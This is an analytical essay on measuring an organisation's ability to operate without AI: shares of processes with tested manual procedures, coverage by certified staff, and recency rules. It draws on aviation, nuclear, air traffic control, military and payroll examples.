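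Losing such work can harm even an organization that once managed without it, because the organization may have changed in the meantime. Suppose the insurer used to ask for receipts with every large claim and stopped once the AI tool was catching fraud rings. If it then switched off the tool, it would have less protection against fraud than before it bought the tool, unless it started asking for receipts again.

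### Work whose manual version has gone

Banks have traditionally monitored transactions with a rules engine, which flags those that match fixed patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit, for analysts to investigate. This counts as manual operation, because the engine is ordinary software and people make the judgements. If a bank dismantles the engine after replacing it with an AI model, the analysts may keep their jobs, but losing the model would leave them with no alerts to investigate and millions of transactions, too many to review by hand.

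A bank that kept its old engine would still not get the same monitoring from it. The Wolfsberg Group stresses that AI monitoring is not meant to replicate the older approach, and that it may miss some activity banks once considered suspicious while finding risks that the rules missed. The group recommends combining rules with machine learning, so a bank that followed its advice would still use some rules. It also suggests that language models could summarize alerts for investigators, which would make the work that people still do partly dependent on AI.

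Although it did not involve AI, the Canadian federal government's payroll overhaul also left nothing to go back to, because the government removed both the old software and the staff positions behind it. In February 2016 it launched a pay system called Phoenix to replace one that was about 40 years old. By then it had eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new centre, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2017).

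Many of the experienced advisers did not move to the centre. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2018) found that, before Phoenix started, each adviser there could handle about 150 employees' pay files, compared with 184 before centralization. The 460 advisers could therefore handle about 69,000 files with the old system, but the 46 departments had 184,000 employees. Keeping the old software would not have been enough, because the centre had enough advisers for less than 40% of the files.

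The department in charge finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and did not test it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems. The consulting company Gartner had recommended running the old and new systems in parallel in case anything went wrong, but the project's executives did not consider its report before the launch. The official Roch Huppé told a parliamentary committee that turning off the old system was one of the key lessons (openparliament.ca, 2022).

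The Wolfsberg Group is less keen on parallel running, which it calls an artefact of less advanced testing. It argues that agreement with the old engine is a poor measure of success if a bank wants its AI to find different crimes, and that the bank can test the model on past data instead. This is a good argument about how to check a new system, but a parallel run also keeps the old system available, which tests on past data cannot do. A bank could follow the group's advice on testing and still maintain its old rules as a fallback.

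### Work that people can do only in small amounts

Some work can be done manually, but far too slowly. The insurer's certified handlers, for example, can settle only 12% of the usual volume of claims. The contact centre in Shelby's example would face a similar problem if the firm cut its staff too far.

This work belongs in the denominator because people can drill it. A small drill can hide a staff shortage, so the insurer should publish each test result alongside the volume that people could sustain by hand.

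### Choosing the denominator

In year 1, the insurer has 40 processes and has tested manual procedures for 24 of them. By year 4 it has 50 processes, including ten new ones that only AI has ever done. Five of the 16 processes that the insurer never tested have also lost their manual version. The insurer has kept its 24 tests up to date but has not added any.

| Basis for the share | Year 1 | Year 4 | Question it answers |
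|---|---|---|---|
| Processes with a manual version | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 35 (69%) | How many of the procedures that the insurer could test has it tested? |
| All current processes | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | How much of today's work has a tested manual procedure? |
| The original 40 processes | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | How much of the year 1 work still has a tested manual procedure? |
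| Value of claims | 70% | 30% | How much of the money passes only through tested processes? |

Leaving out the 15 processes with no manual version raises the share from 60% to 69%, although the insurer has tested nothing new. If it dismantled the manual versions of its 11 remaining untested processes, the share would reach 100%. The 69% is useful to whoever runs the drills, but it would mislead a board asking whether the insurer could work without AI.

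Managers could also inflate this figure by claiming that a difficult process has no manual version. To prevent that, the insurer could classify a process as having no manual version only if the insurer could not stage even a small drill within a month with its current people and software. The month is arbitrary, but a fixed limit would make it harder to excuse an overdue test.

The second row's denominator changes as the insurer adds and drops processes. Of the three counts, that row's 48% best describes the insurer's present position. Only 35 of the 50 processes have a manual version, so the figure cannot rise above 70% unless the insurer creates more. Publishing that ceiling would show how much of the shortfall more drills could fix.

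Keeping the list to the original 40 processes shows whether the insurer has lost any tested procedures. It has not, so the share stays at 60%. But a fixed list gradually becomes outdated, and this one omits all ten new processes. When the insurer adopts a new list, it should calculate that year's share on both lists, so that readers do not mistake a drop from 60% to 48% for a sudden loss of tested procedures.

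The value-weighted share counts a claim only if every process it passed through has a tested manual procedure. It could fall from 70% to 30% if the insurer started sending all large claims through one of the new AI-only checks, even if it kept all 24 of its tested procedures. Weighting by hours of manual work helps when comparing ordinary processes, but it would not work here because the 700 working days needed to compare one day's claims by hand would dominate the total.

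### Reporting work that nobody can test

The simplest solution is to count the groups separately, as 24 processes tested, 11 untested and 15 with no manual version. Dismantling a manual version would then increase the last number instead of improving the share. But the count treats all 15 alike, even though the insurer could stop some for weeks and could not safely stop others for even a day.

The insurer could instead record an infinite time to manual operation for each of the 15. This prevents a spreadsheet from skipping them as blank cells, but it also makes the average time infinite. The median would still be finite if the other 35 processes all had finite times. An infinite time is reasonable for comparing 2 million pairs of claims by hand, which no realistic number of people could do, but it is too pessimistic for work that an organization could rebuild. If a bank needed eight months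 to restore its rules engine and train analysts, it should report eight months and label the figure as an estimate.

A third approach is to classify each process by what would happen if the AI stopped. The insurer's 15 might divide as follows.

| Without AI | Processes | Example | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software takes over | 4 | A database search finds claims that share a phone number or bank account | Date of the last test and what the software misses |
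| People do a reduced volume | 3 | Inspectors visit some storm-damaged roofs, where AI checked aerial photos of them all | Volume they could sustain |
| The insurer suspends the work | 6 | Customers stop receiving personalized safety advice | Longest acceptable suspension |
| No safe option | 2 | The insurer cannot screen payments because it has retired its rules engine | Who accepted the risk and how the insurer will reduce it |

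Without payment screening, the insurer has no safe option. If it kept paying claims, it might pay criminals, and if it stopped, customers with urgent claims would go without money.

This classification is the most informative of the three approaches, but it depends on judgement and needs its own evidence. A database search that nobody has run for two years is no more reliable than an untested manual procedure. The right class can also change during an outage. The insurer might safely suspend a fraud check for a day, but after a month criminals could be exploiting the gap. The insurer should therefore publish the classification with the separate count and record how long each alternative would remain acceptable.

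### Aircraft that depend on computers

Engineers have deliberately built some machines that people cannot operate without computers. One was the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft*, the design was highly unstable, and computers kept it under control by sending up to 40 commands a second to its control surfaces. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that the X-29 was "unflyable" without a digital flight computer. Engineers had concluded that if all three flight computers failed together, the aircraft would break up before the pilot could eject.

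Because a pilot could not fly the X-29 unaided, its designers relied on redundancy, giving each of the three digital computers an analogue backup. NASA describes the risk of total failure as equivalent to that of mechanical failure in a conventional aircraft. The two X-29s flew 422 research missions and both survived, but that record is too short to confirm such a low risk. Even with no total failures, 422 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.7% per flight. Confidence in the aircraft therefore had to come mainly from analysis of its design.

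Airliners must meet a much stricter standard. In an Airbus A320, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and move the control surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) explains that any catastrophic combination of failures must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. On the A340-600, any one of four computers can control the aircraft's pitch. Airbus uses two different types of computer so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. On one A340 flight, a single component failure temporarily affected all three primary computers, but the aircraft also had secondary computers of a different type.

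Airbus adds an "ultimate back-up" that is separate from these computers. On the A320 it is a mechanical link to the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer, while on the A380 it is electrical (Traverse, 2003). It is meant to keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew restores the main controls. The backup doesn't count toward certification, so the main system must meet the safety standard without it. A firm that cites human oversight to excuse an unreliable AI is instead using the backup to make up for a main system that falls short.

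The insurer cannot justify its dependence on AI in the same way. Its AI components fail far more often than flight computers do, and a supplier can withdraw a model that still works, whereas an aircraft carries its computers on board.

### Reactors that do not rely on operators in an accident

US rules for new reactors now include a formal way of deciding that safety does not depend on human action. The NRC published the final rules, Part 53 of the federal energy regulations, in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and they took effect on April 29, 2026.

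Part 53 has a category called "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, meaning plants that can limit the consequences of an accident without help from people. A plant belongs in this category only if the NRC determines, when approving its operating licence, that the design meets five criteria. *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists them:

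- The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident.
- Risk assessments show that it would do so in all the events that the licensee must analyse.
- The licensee's analysis of safety functions shows that none of the required functions relies on human action.
- The plant responds using only features that credible human errors could not disable and that would not need manual operation if equipment failed.
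- The plant does not need important human actions to provide its additional layers of protection.

These plants still need people. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and the design must let them start a shutdown immediately from where they are. The operators must be qualified to do this under *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. The licensee must also ensure that the design continues to meet the five criteria, so it cannot rely indefinitely on the NRC's original decision.

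The rules also require every applicant to describe how it assigns safety functions to people, automation or features of the plant itself. Organizations that use AI could make a similar list. At the insurer, it would show which functions had deliberately been left without a manual version and which had simply lost theirs.

A reactor can be designed to shut down and remain safe without human help, but if the insurer shuts down, people with urgent claims do not get paid. Its operators' ability to switch off the AI is therefore much less useful than a reactor operator's ability to start a shutdown, unless the insurer has another way to settle those claims.

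### Deciding to have no manual version

Organizations have good reasons not to maintain a manual version of everything. People can be slow and make mistakes, and ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, expects designers to minimize dependence on human action to keep a plant safe. Some AI work is also unimportant enough to suspend. If the insurer spent money on practising writing personalized safety advice by hand, it would have less to spend on certifying people to settle urgent claims.

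This argument is convincing for many of the insurer's 15 processes, but someone still needs to decide which ones. Shelby says a firm with no workable fallback for a critical service must either explicitly accept and manage that exposure or invest in an alternative. The Wolfsberg Group similarly wants senior managers to understand and accept any change in the suspicious activity a bank will report. Canada's pay executives, by contrast, launched Phoenix without considering the advice to keep the old system running.

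For each process, the insurer could record who approved having no manual version and why, what would happen if the AI stopped, and how long that would be acceptable. As with the reactor rules, the approval should come from someone outside the team that wants to use the AI. It should also expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the process is used for more important work.

A series of explicit decisions can still create a dependence on AI that nobody chose. Each of the 15 approvals might be reasonable on its own, yet together they could reduce the share of claims, by value, that pass only through tested processes from 70% to 30%. Before approving another, the board should see how it would change that share. The board could also set a minimum of, say, 50%, and require managers to create and test manual procedures for other processes before adding any AI-only process that would take the share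 below the minimum.

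## The number of people certified for each function

A manual procedure that has passed a drill is useful only if the insurer has enough people who can carry it out. It can check by calculating coverage, the share of the minimum service that its certified people could deliver:

coverage = certified people × share available at short notice × unaided output per person ÷ minimum load

If all 60 of the insurer's certified handlers are at work, coverage is 60 × 100% × 4 ÷ 400, or 60%. On most days some of them will be ill, on leave or busy with other duties. If only 80% could start the same morning, they would settle 192 claims and coverage would be 48%. At that availability, the insurer would need 125 certified people to settle 400 claims, which is more than its entire staff.

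The output per person should come from recent drills. Using the pre-AI rate of five claims a day would raise the reported coverage from 60% to 75%. Managers could also raise it from 60% to 80% by cutting the minimum from 400 urgent claims to 300, even though staff would settle no more claims than before. The insurer should therefore publish all four numbers in the formula as well as the result.

### The weakest function

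The calculation so far treats settlement as a single job. Suppose each urgent claim also needs a second person to review it for fraud and a third to release the payment.

| Function | People certified | Claims each can handle a day | Daily capacity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 60 | 4 | 240 | 60% |
| Fraud review | 20 | 12 | 240 | 60% |
| Payment release | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100% |

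Average coverage is 73%, but the insurer could pay at most 240 claims a day because each claim must pass through all three functions before the customer gets any money. Certifying more people to release payments would not raise that limit. But if eight of the ten people who release payments left, the insurer could pay only 80 claims a day, even though its staff would still hold 82 of the 90 certificates.

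### People with two certificates

The table also counts some people twice, because 15 of the 20 fraud reviewers are among the 60 certified handlers. The 90 certificates therefore belong to only 75 people. If those 15 spend the day reviewing fraud, the other 45 handlers can settle 180 claims, and settlement coverage drops to 45%. If the 15 settle claims instead, only five people are left to review fraud.

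| People with both certificates who review fraud | Claims settled | Claims reviewed for fraud | Claims the insurer can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 192 | 204 | 192 |
| 15 | 180 | 240 | 180 |

The insurer can pay at most 192 claims a day, or 48% of the minimum, although both functions appeared to have 60% coverage.

Each person can work in only one function at a time, so managers have to divide people in the way that lets the slowest function handle the most claims. With three functions, they can solve this assignment problem by trying every division by hand. With dozens, they would need a computer and a list of each person's certificates, because the totals for each function do not show who is certified for more than one.

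Managers can quickly check any group of functions by counting everyone certified for at least one of them, each person once, and comparing the total with the number of people the group needs at once. Settling and reviewing 400 claims a day would take 100 handlers and 34 fraud reviewers, or 134 people. The insurer has only 65 people with one or both certificates, so it could not staff both functions at that volume, however it assigned them.

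The overlap also limits how far training can help. The insurer has 40 staff who are not certified to settle claims, but they include the other five fraud reviewers and the ten people who release payments. If those 15 stayed in their own jobs, the insurer could have at most 85 handlers, who would settle 340 claims a day. To reach 400, it would have to recruit from outside.

### Projecting the number

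If 10% of certified people leave each year and the insurer certifies no one new, the number remaining after *t* years is 60 × 0.9ᵗ. After five years, about 35 remain, who could settle 140 claims a day, or 35% of the minimum. This estimate is optimistic because some who stay may lose their skill or let their certificates lapse.

The insurer has to certify six people a year to keep 60 certified, because 10% leave each year. If it certifies three a year, the number gradually falls towards 30, where the number leaving each year equals the three who join.

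People hired at around the same time may leave at around the same time. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a wave of retirements that peaked in 2007 among controllers hired after a strike in the early 1980s. Many of the insurer's handlers may have learned the job in the same few years before AI arrived, so a projection should use their actual ages and likely retirement dates.

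Training time determines how far ahead an organization has to start training people. The insurer needs 30 working days to certify a group of handlers. Controllers need two to three years, so the FAA hires them that far in advance, and many never qualify. For fiscal year 2026, the FAA planned 2,200 hires and expected to lose 743 trainees at its academy and another 208 during later training. If a third of the insurer's trainees dropped out, it would have to start training nine people to certify six.

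As the number of certified handlers falls, it also gets harder for the insurer to spare some of them as instructors. Ten instructors would be a sixth of today's 60 handlers but more than a quarter of the 35 left after five years, and the remaining 25 could settle only 100 claims a day. The FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on its workforce growth and says trainees take longer to become fully certified if a facility regularly relies on them to fill positions. The insurer could have the same problem if it put half-trained handlers to work on simple claims during an outage.

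### Former employees and contractors

Retired workers helped Norsk Hydro recover, but the insurer could not know in advance whether its own retirees would help. It should count former employees only if they have passed a current assessment and agreed to return at short notice.

Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a reactor operator's licence expires when the operator stops working for the company that runs the plant, so former employees don't count as certified. Each licence is valid at only one facility. Air traffic controllers who move to another facility must also train there before they are fully certified again, and about 1,000 previously certified controllers were doing so in April 2026.

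An insurer could count contractors if it had assessed them on its own software and had a contract that reserved their time. Without that contract, a company with 30 qualified handlers could promise the same 30 to five insurers, which would together report 150. If all five insurers lost their AI on the same day, each might get only six handlers.

### Air traffic controllers

The FAA's workforce plans have long reported the number of certified professional controllers, who are fully certified at their facility. This count resembles the number of people certified for each function, but it does not measure the ability to work without AI. Trainees can work independently only in the positions for which they have already qualified.

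These were the numbers in September 2025, compared with the FAA's 2026 target of 12,563.

| People counted | Number | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers | 10,693 | 85% |
| Also counting those retraining after a move | 11,694 | 93% |
| Also counting other trainees at facilities | 14,223 | 113% |
| Entire workforce, including academy students | 14,832 | 118% |

The FAA could appear to have a shortage or a surplus, depending on which row it used. Growth in the workforce can be misleading for the same reason. According to the FAA's 2025 plan, the number of controllers and trainees increased by 411 in fiscal year 2024, but certified controllers and those retraining after a move made up only 108 of that increase. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* that the agency took on a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026 but was still about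 1,500 certified controllers below its target in August. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028 but expects the number of certified controllers to grow by only about 620 in that period, partly because many of the new hires will still be in training.

The national total also doesn't show local shortages. In September 2025, Teterboro Tower in New Jersey had 16 certified controllers against a target of 28, while Akron-Canton Tower in Ohio had 19 against a target of 15. Akron's four extra controllers would have to train at Teterboro before they could fill in there. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* that shortages were still affecting several major airports.

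### The dispute over the controller target

The FAA's 2026 plan, released in May, reduced the target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563 (AIN, 2026). The lower target alone cut the September 2025 shortage by more than half, from 3,940 to 1,870. This helps explain why published estimates of the shortage differ. Rogelberg, in *Facing a decadeslong shortage, the FAA has now hired more than 2,000*, puts it at more than 3,000, about twice Daleo's figure.

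Most of the reduction came from a new assumption about controllers' availability. The FAA multiplies its staffing needs by a factor that allows for leave, training and other time away from controlling traffic, and it lowered this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target changes in proportion to the factor, the lower factor accounts for about 1,850 of the 2,070 positions removed. The FAA describes the new factor as a more accurate assessment of controllers' time and says it drew on a review by the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies.

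Cooper reports in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* that the agency also told the public that better scheduling would let it manage with fewer people. In its plan, the agency acknowledges that it does not yet use any automated tools to optimize schedules and that local managers still do this work by hand. Lowering the target before those tools are in use would be risky if the lower number depends on them.

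The controllers' union, NATCA, developed a joint staffing model with the FAA in 2015. It had no part in the new plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. Flying Magazine reports that the union disputes the new model and believes it rests on faulty research that contributed to the shortage. The Transportation Research Board had concluded that the FAA's older staffing models were sound but needed improvement.

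The FAA's data partly support both sides. Controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift controlling traffic in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008, which suggests that better schedules could increase capacity. The FAA calculates that raising the average to five hours would meet its target. But overtime rose from 1.7% of working time in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, and the FAA considers recent levels unreasonable and warns of fatigue and burnout. Asking tired controllers to direct traffic for longer could make both worse, unless better schedules also reduced overtime.

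The FAA also plans to adopt a measure called the controller-equivalent workforce, which counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller. This is reasonable because trainees do some of the work, but the result depends on the fraction used. If, for illustration, each of the 3,530 trainees at facilities counted as half a controller, the September 2025 workforce would be equivalent to 12,458 certified controllers, or 99% of the target. A change in counting could therefore almost eliminate the remaining shortage. The insurer would face the same choice with handlers who can settle only simple claims, and it should continue to report the number of fully certified people separately.

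### Licensed operators at nuclear reactors

US nuclear rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, so nobody has to estimate how many would be available in an emergency. Under section 50.54(m) of the federal energy regulations (eCFR), a site with one reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on duty while the reactor is running. A site running three reactors from three control rooms must have at least four senior operators and six operators. The senior operator who supervises fuel loading may have no other duties at the time, which prevents one kind of double counting.

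The NRC published this rule in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1991 it warned that the minimum covered only licensed operators, and that some plants had given operations staff extra duties in firefighting and security. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes a similar concern about shift technical advisors, the engineers who help a crew understand an accident. At some plants, these advisors would also have to lead the fire brigade or handle communications during the same emergency. A shift could therefore have met the minimum for licensed operators without having enough people to carry out all its emergency duties.

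In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licensees replied, and all 110 confirmed that their staffing was adequate to handle the kinds of events behind the warning. A study for the NRC examined seven sites more closely and found that licensees had no systematic process for deciding how many people they needed. Their formal requirements for licensed operators equalled the legal minimum. They usually had more people than that on duty, but they were also trying to cut costs. When the researchers walked staff through accident scenarios, plants with similar reactors assigned work very differently.

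The NRC decided that this evidence did not justify new requirements for every plant. It was still much better evidence than the survey, because the researchers looked at who would do each task.

The NRC's newer Part 53 rules let some applicants propose their own numbers in a staffing plan instead of following the table. According to draft NRC guidance, staffing can then suit the plant's design and the operators' workload. This should be more accurate than a fixed minimum, but it will make plants harder to compare. Neither approach shows whether the pool of licensed operators is shrinking, because a plant could fill every shift for years with fewer people working more overtime.

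### Military readiness ratings

US military units report a personnel rating from P-1, the best, to P-4. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011) sets common rules for readiness reports. In the Marine Corps, a P-1 unit has enough people for its full wartime mission, while a P-4 unit has too few to undertake it. Semper Admin Portal's *Unit Readiness Reporting* explains that the rating comes from the lowest of three scores, for people assigned, people available and critical specialties filled. Two common errors are averaging the three scores and forgetting to subtract people who are in hospital or deployed elsewhere.

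Using the lowest score as the overall rating keeps a surplus in one area from hiding a shortage in another, but it also means that one badly designed score can distort the rating. Usrey (2014), in *Changing personnel readiness reporting to measure capability*, argues that this happened in the US Army, where one score was the share of required positions filled by available soldiers qualified in the right specialty. A unit with 91% of its people available would normally be P-1, but if only 73% of its positions had a qualified soldier, it had to report P-3.

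Usrey, an Army personnel officer, contends that many units had the right soldiers but had not assigned them to the correct positions in the personnel software. In October 2012, 26 of 127 units reported P-1, and 57 would have under the measure Usrey proposed. The Army also reviewed 55 brigades that deployed between 2008 and 2012. In the six months before deployment, 70% reported below P-1 because of this score, yet all 55 reported P-1 in their first report after deploying.

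Usrey treats this as confirmation that the score measured paperwork. That is plausible, but the brigades may also have received more qualified soldiers shortly before they left, and Usrey does not report how many they gained. The proposed replacement would also be more lenient, because it would count soldiers assigned to a unit even if they were unavailable and would let some fill posts one grade above their own. The Army reissued its reporting regulation, *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration*, in 2022, so its current scores may differ.

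A count of a unit's own people can also miss a shortage in another organization it depends on. The Space Force relies on the Air Force to run its bases and to provide security and legal work. Defense One (2026) reports that congressional investigators found a 22% shortfall in the support staff the Air Force provides, and that one Space Force unit had to close one of its six fire stations. The insurer's count should include the engineers who keep its payment system running, even if they work for another company.

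## Recency and requalification rules in aviation and nuclear power

A certificate shows only what someone could do on the day of the assessment. If one of the insurer's 60 certified handlers passed three years ago and has watched AI settle claims ever since, the insurer cannot assume they could still settle four claims a day. It therefore needs a rule for when a certificate is no longer valid.

Aviation and nuclear power have had recency and requalification rules for decades. A recency rule allows a person to perform a function only if they have done it often enough within a recent period. Requalification is the training, supervised work or testing that restores or renews a qualification.

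### Three landings in 90 days

A US airline may not use a pilot on a type of aircraft unless the pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the preceding 90 days, according to the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*. The pilot can make all three in a simulator if it is Level B or higher, on a scale from A to D, and the FAA has approved it for takeoffs and landings. Qualified people must fill every required crew seat, and the crew must operate the simulator as they would an aircraft in normal flight, without using its repositioning feature to jump from one landing to the next approach.

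A pilot who misses the limit must make three takeoffs and landings, in the aircraft or a simulator, supervised by a check pilot, who is authorized to assess other pilots. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest minimum the airline is allowed to use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot may require more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

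Returning is harder than staying current because a returning pilot must handle a failed engine, which ordinary flights rarely involve. But the rule requires the same three takeoffs and landings whether a pilot lapsed yesterday or a year ago, so the check pilot and separate training rules have to account for a longer absence.

### Seven shifts a quarter

A licensed operator at a US power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, according to the eCFR. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. At non-power reactors, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours per quarter.

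Because the rule uses calendar quarters, an operator can be away for much longer than three months. An operator who worked only the first five days of January and the last five of June, in 12-hour shifts, would satisfy the rule for both quarters despite a gap of 171 days. A pilot could not do this, because the 90-day window moves forward every day.

Before an operator who has not met the recency requirement can return, a plant representative must certify that the operator's qualifications are current and valid. The operator must also have completed 40 hours of shift work, under the direction of a licensed colleague, in the position the operator will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handover procedures.

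Operators also requalify continuously, whether or not they have lapsed. Each requalification programme lasts up to 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they carry out a sample of tasks. If they fail, the NRC may require proof that they have completed more training before they return to licensed duties.

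The standard programme lists 27 control operations and plant faults. Operators practise 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, where they apply to the plant's design. The list includes a power change of at least 10% under manual control and the malfunction of an automatic control system. Operators can practise on a simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing others. A plant does not have to follow the list if the NRC approves a programme based on the plant's own analysis of the job.

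These requirements were in force in August 2026, but the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that one proposal on reactor licensing and oversight would apply to existing plants. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives February and March 2027 as the expected dates for final rules in this area. Anyone adapting the operator requirements should recheck them then.

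### Events, hours and tests

Landing counts, shift hours and operating tests provide different evidence.

| Criterion | Example | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | The person has recently done this task | The rest of the job, and how well they did the task |
| Hours on duty | Seven 8-hour shifts in a quarter | The person has recently worked with this equipment and crew | Whether they did anything by hand |
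| Performance | Annual operating test | The person can do the sampled tasks to a set standard | Tasks outside the sample, and performance without warning |

Pilots usually control the aircraft manually only during takeoff and landing, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide for airlines. Three landings therefore don't show that a pilot could fly by hand for an hour or navigate without a computer.

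*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Faulty airspeed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. The accident report's list of contributing causes included the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude, which the crew would not have practiced through recent landings.

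Hours on shift are weaker evidence of manual skill. The eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* counts hours when a person holds a shift position that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them. The operator does not have to touch the controls, so at a plant running steadily they could spend most of the 56 hours watching automatic systems. The hours still have value, because an operator who has been on shift knows which equipment is out of service and how the crew works. But a similar rule would be nearly useless to the insurer, because a handler could meet it by spending 56 hours approving settlements that AI had worked out.

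A performance test gives the most direct evidence, provided people can't rehearse its exact contents. The FAA warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not measure their skill in other situations. It suggests unexpected tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or the computed steering cues that pilots normally follow.

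Both industries require recent practice and tests of proficiency. Airline pilots must make a certain number of landings and take recurrent training and proficiency checks, and reactor operators must work a certain number of shifts and take tests. Regulators have given performance more weight in some programmes. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) replaces fixed training hours with proficiency-based training and evaluation, which airlines develop from a detailed analysis of the job.

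### How well airline pilots fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. All worked for US airlines, so the 90-day rule applied to them, and they had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. The researchers had them fly with different amounts of automation and counted errors large enough to matter in operation.

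The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 5 of 48 with it off. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate decline.

They did much worse when they had to navigate with older radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles when locating the point where a pilot must abandon the approach if the runway is not in sight. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

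The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a failed instrument. Twelve pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, even though the other altimeters were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings in airline training did no better than the rest, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

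Casner and colleagues regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This is a good reason not to count time spent monitoring automation as practice, though it does not prove that inattention had eroded the pilots' skills. The study also lacks earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

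Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that had already found this split between hand control and thinking. Pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand control but became much worse at remembering procedures, tracking their position and recognizing abnormal situations. US rules for private flying reflect that difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still legally fly without passengers under visual rules, but the limit is six months under the more demanding instrument rules.

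Other studies are less reassuring about manual flying skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew an instrument approach by hand. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots and also found that practice and training made a significant difference. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

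These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation, which can increase well before a pilot crosses an operational limit. In the fleet comparison, pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul work, so the two groups may differ in ways other than practice. Still, the finding about recent practice supports a recency rule and suggests that the insurer should not exempt its most experienced handlers.

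### The FAA's advice on hand flying

The FAA's non-binding 2022 guidance urges airlines to let pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. Airlines should also have a policy for restoring manual skills after both short and long absences.

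The FAA sets a minimum number of landings, but it advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they are based on validated scientific evidence. This is reasonable because a pilot trying to meet a quota at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot in bad weather. But without a minimum or a good test, an airline could encourage manual flying for years without knowing whether its pilots were doing enough.

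### When pilots could not stay current

In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic grounded so many flights that large numbers of pilots could not make three landings in 90 days. About 100,000 pilots worldwide were working very few hours or were on long-term leave, according to the South China Morning Post's *Safety worries take front seat as rusty pilots make errors*. Simulators could not fully replace the missed flying, because training centres had closed or reduced class sizes.

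The FAA responded by giving pilots at participating airlines, from March 2020, two calendar months beyond the month in which their landings were due. A pilot whose 90 days ran out on August 1 could keep flying until October 31, about six months after their last qualifying landings. As flights increased, the FAA's *Exemption No. 18511C* (2020) reduced the extension to one month for pilots whose landings were due from October to December. Each airline had to assess the risk and explain how it would keep these pilots proficient.

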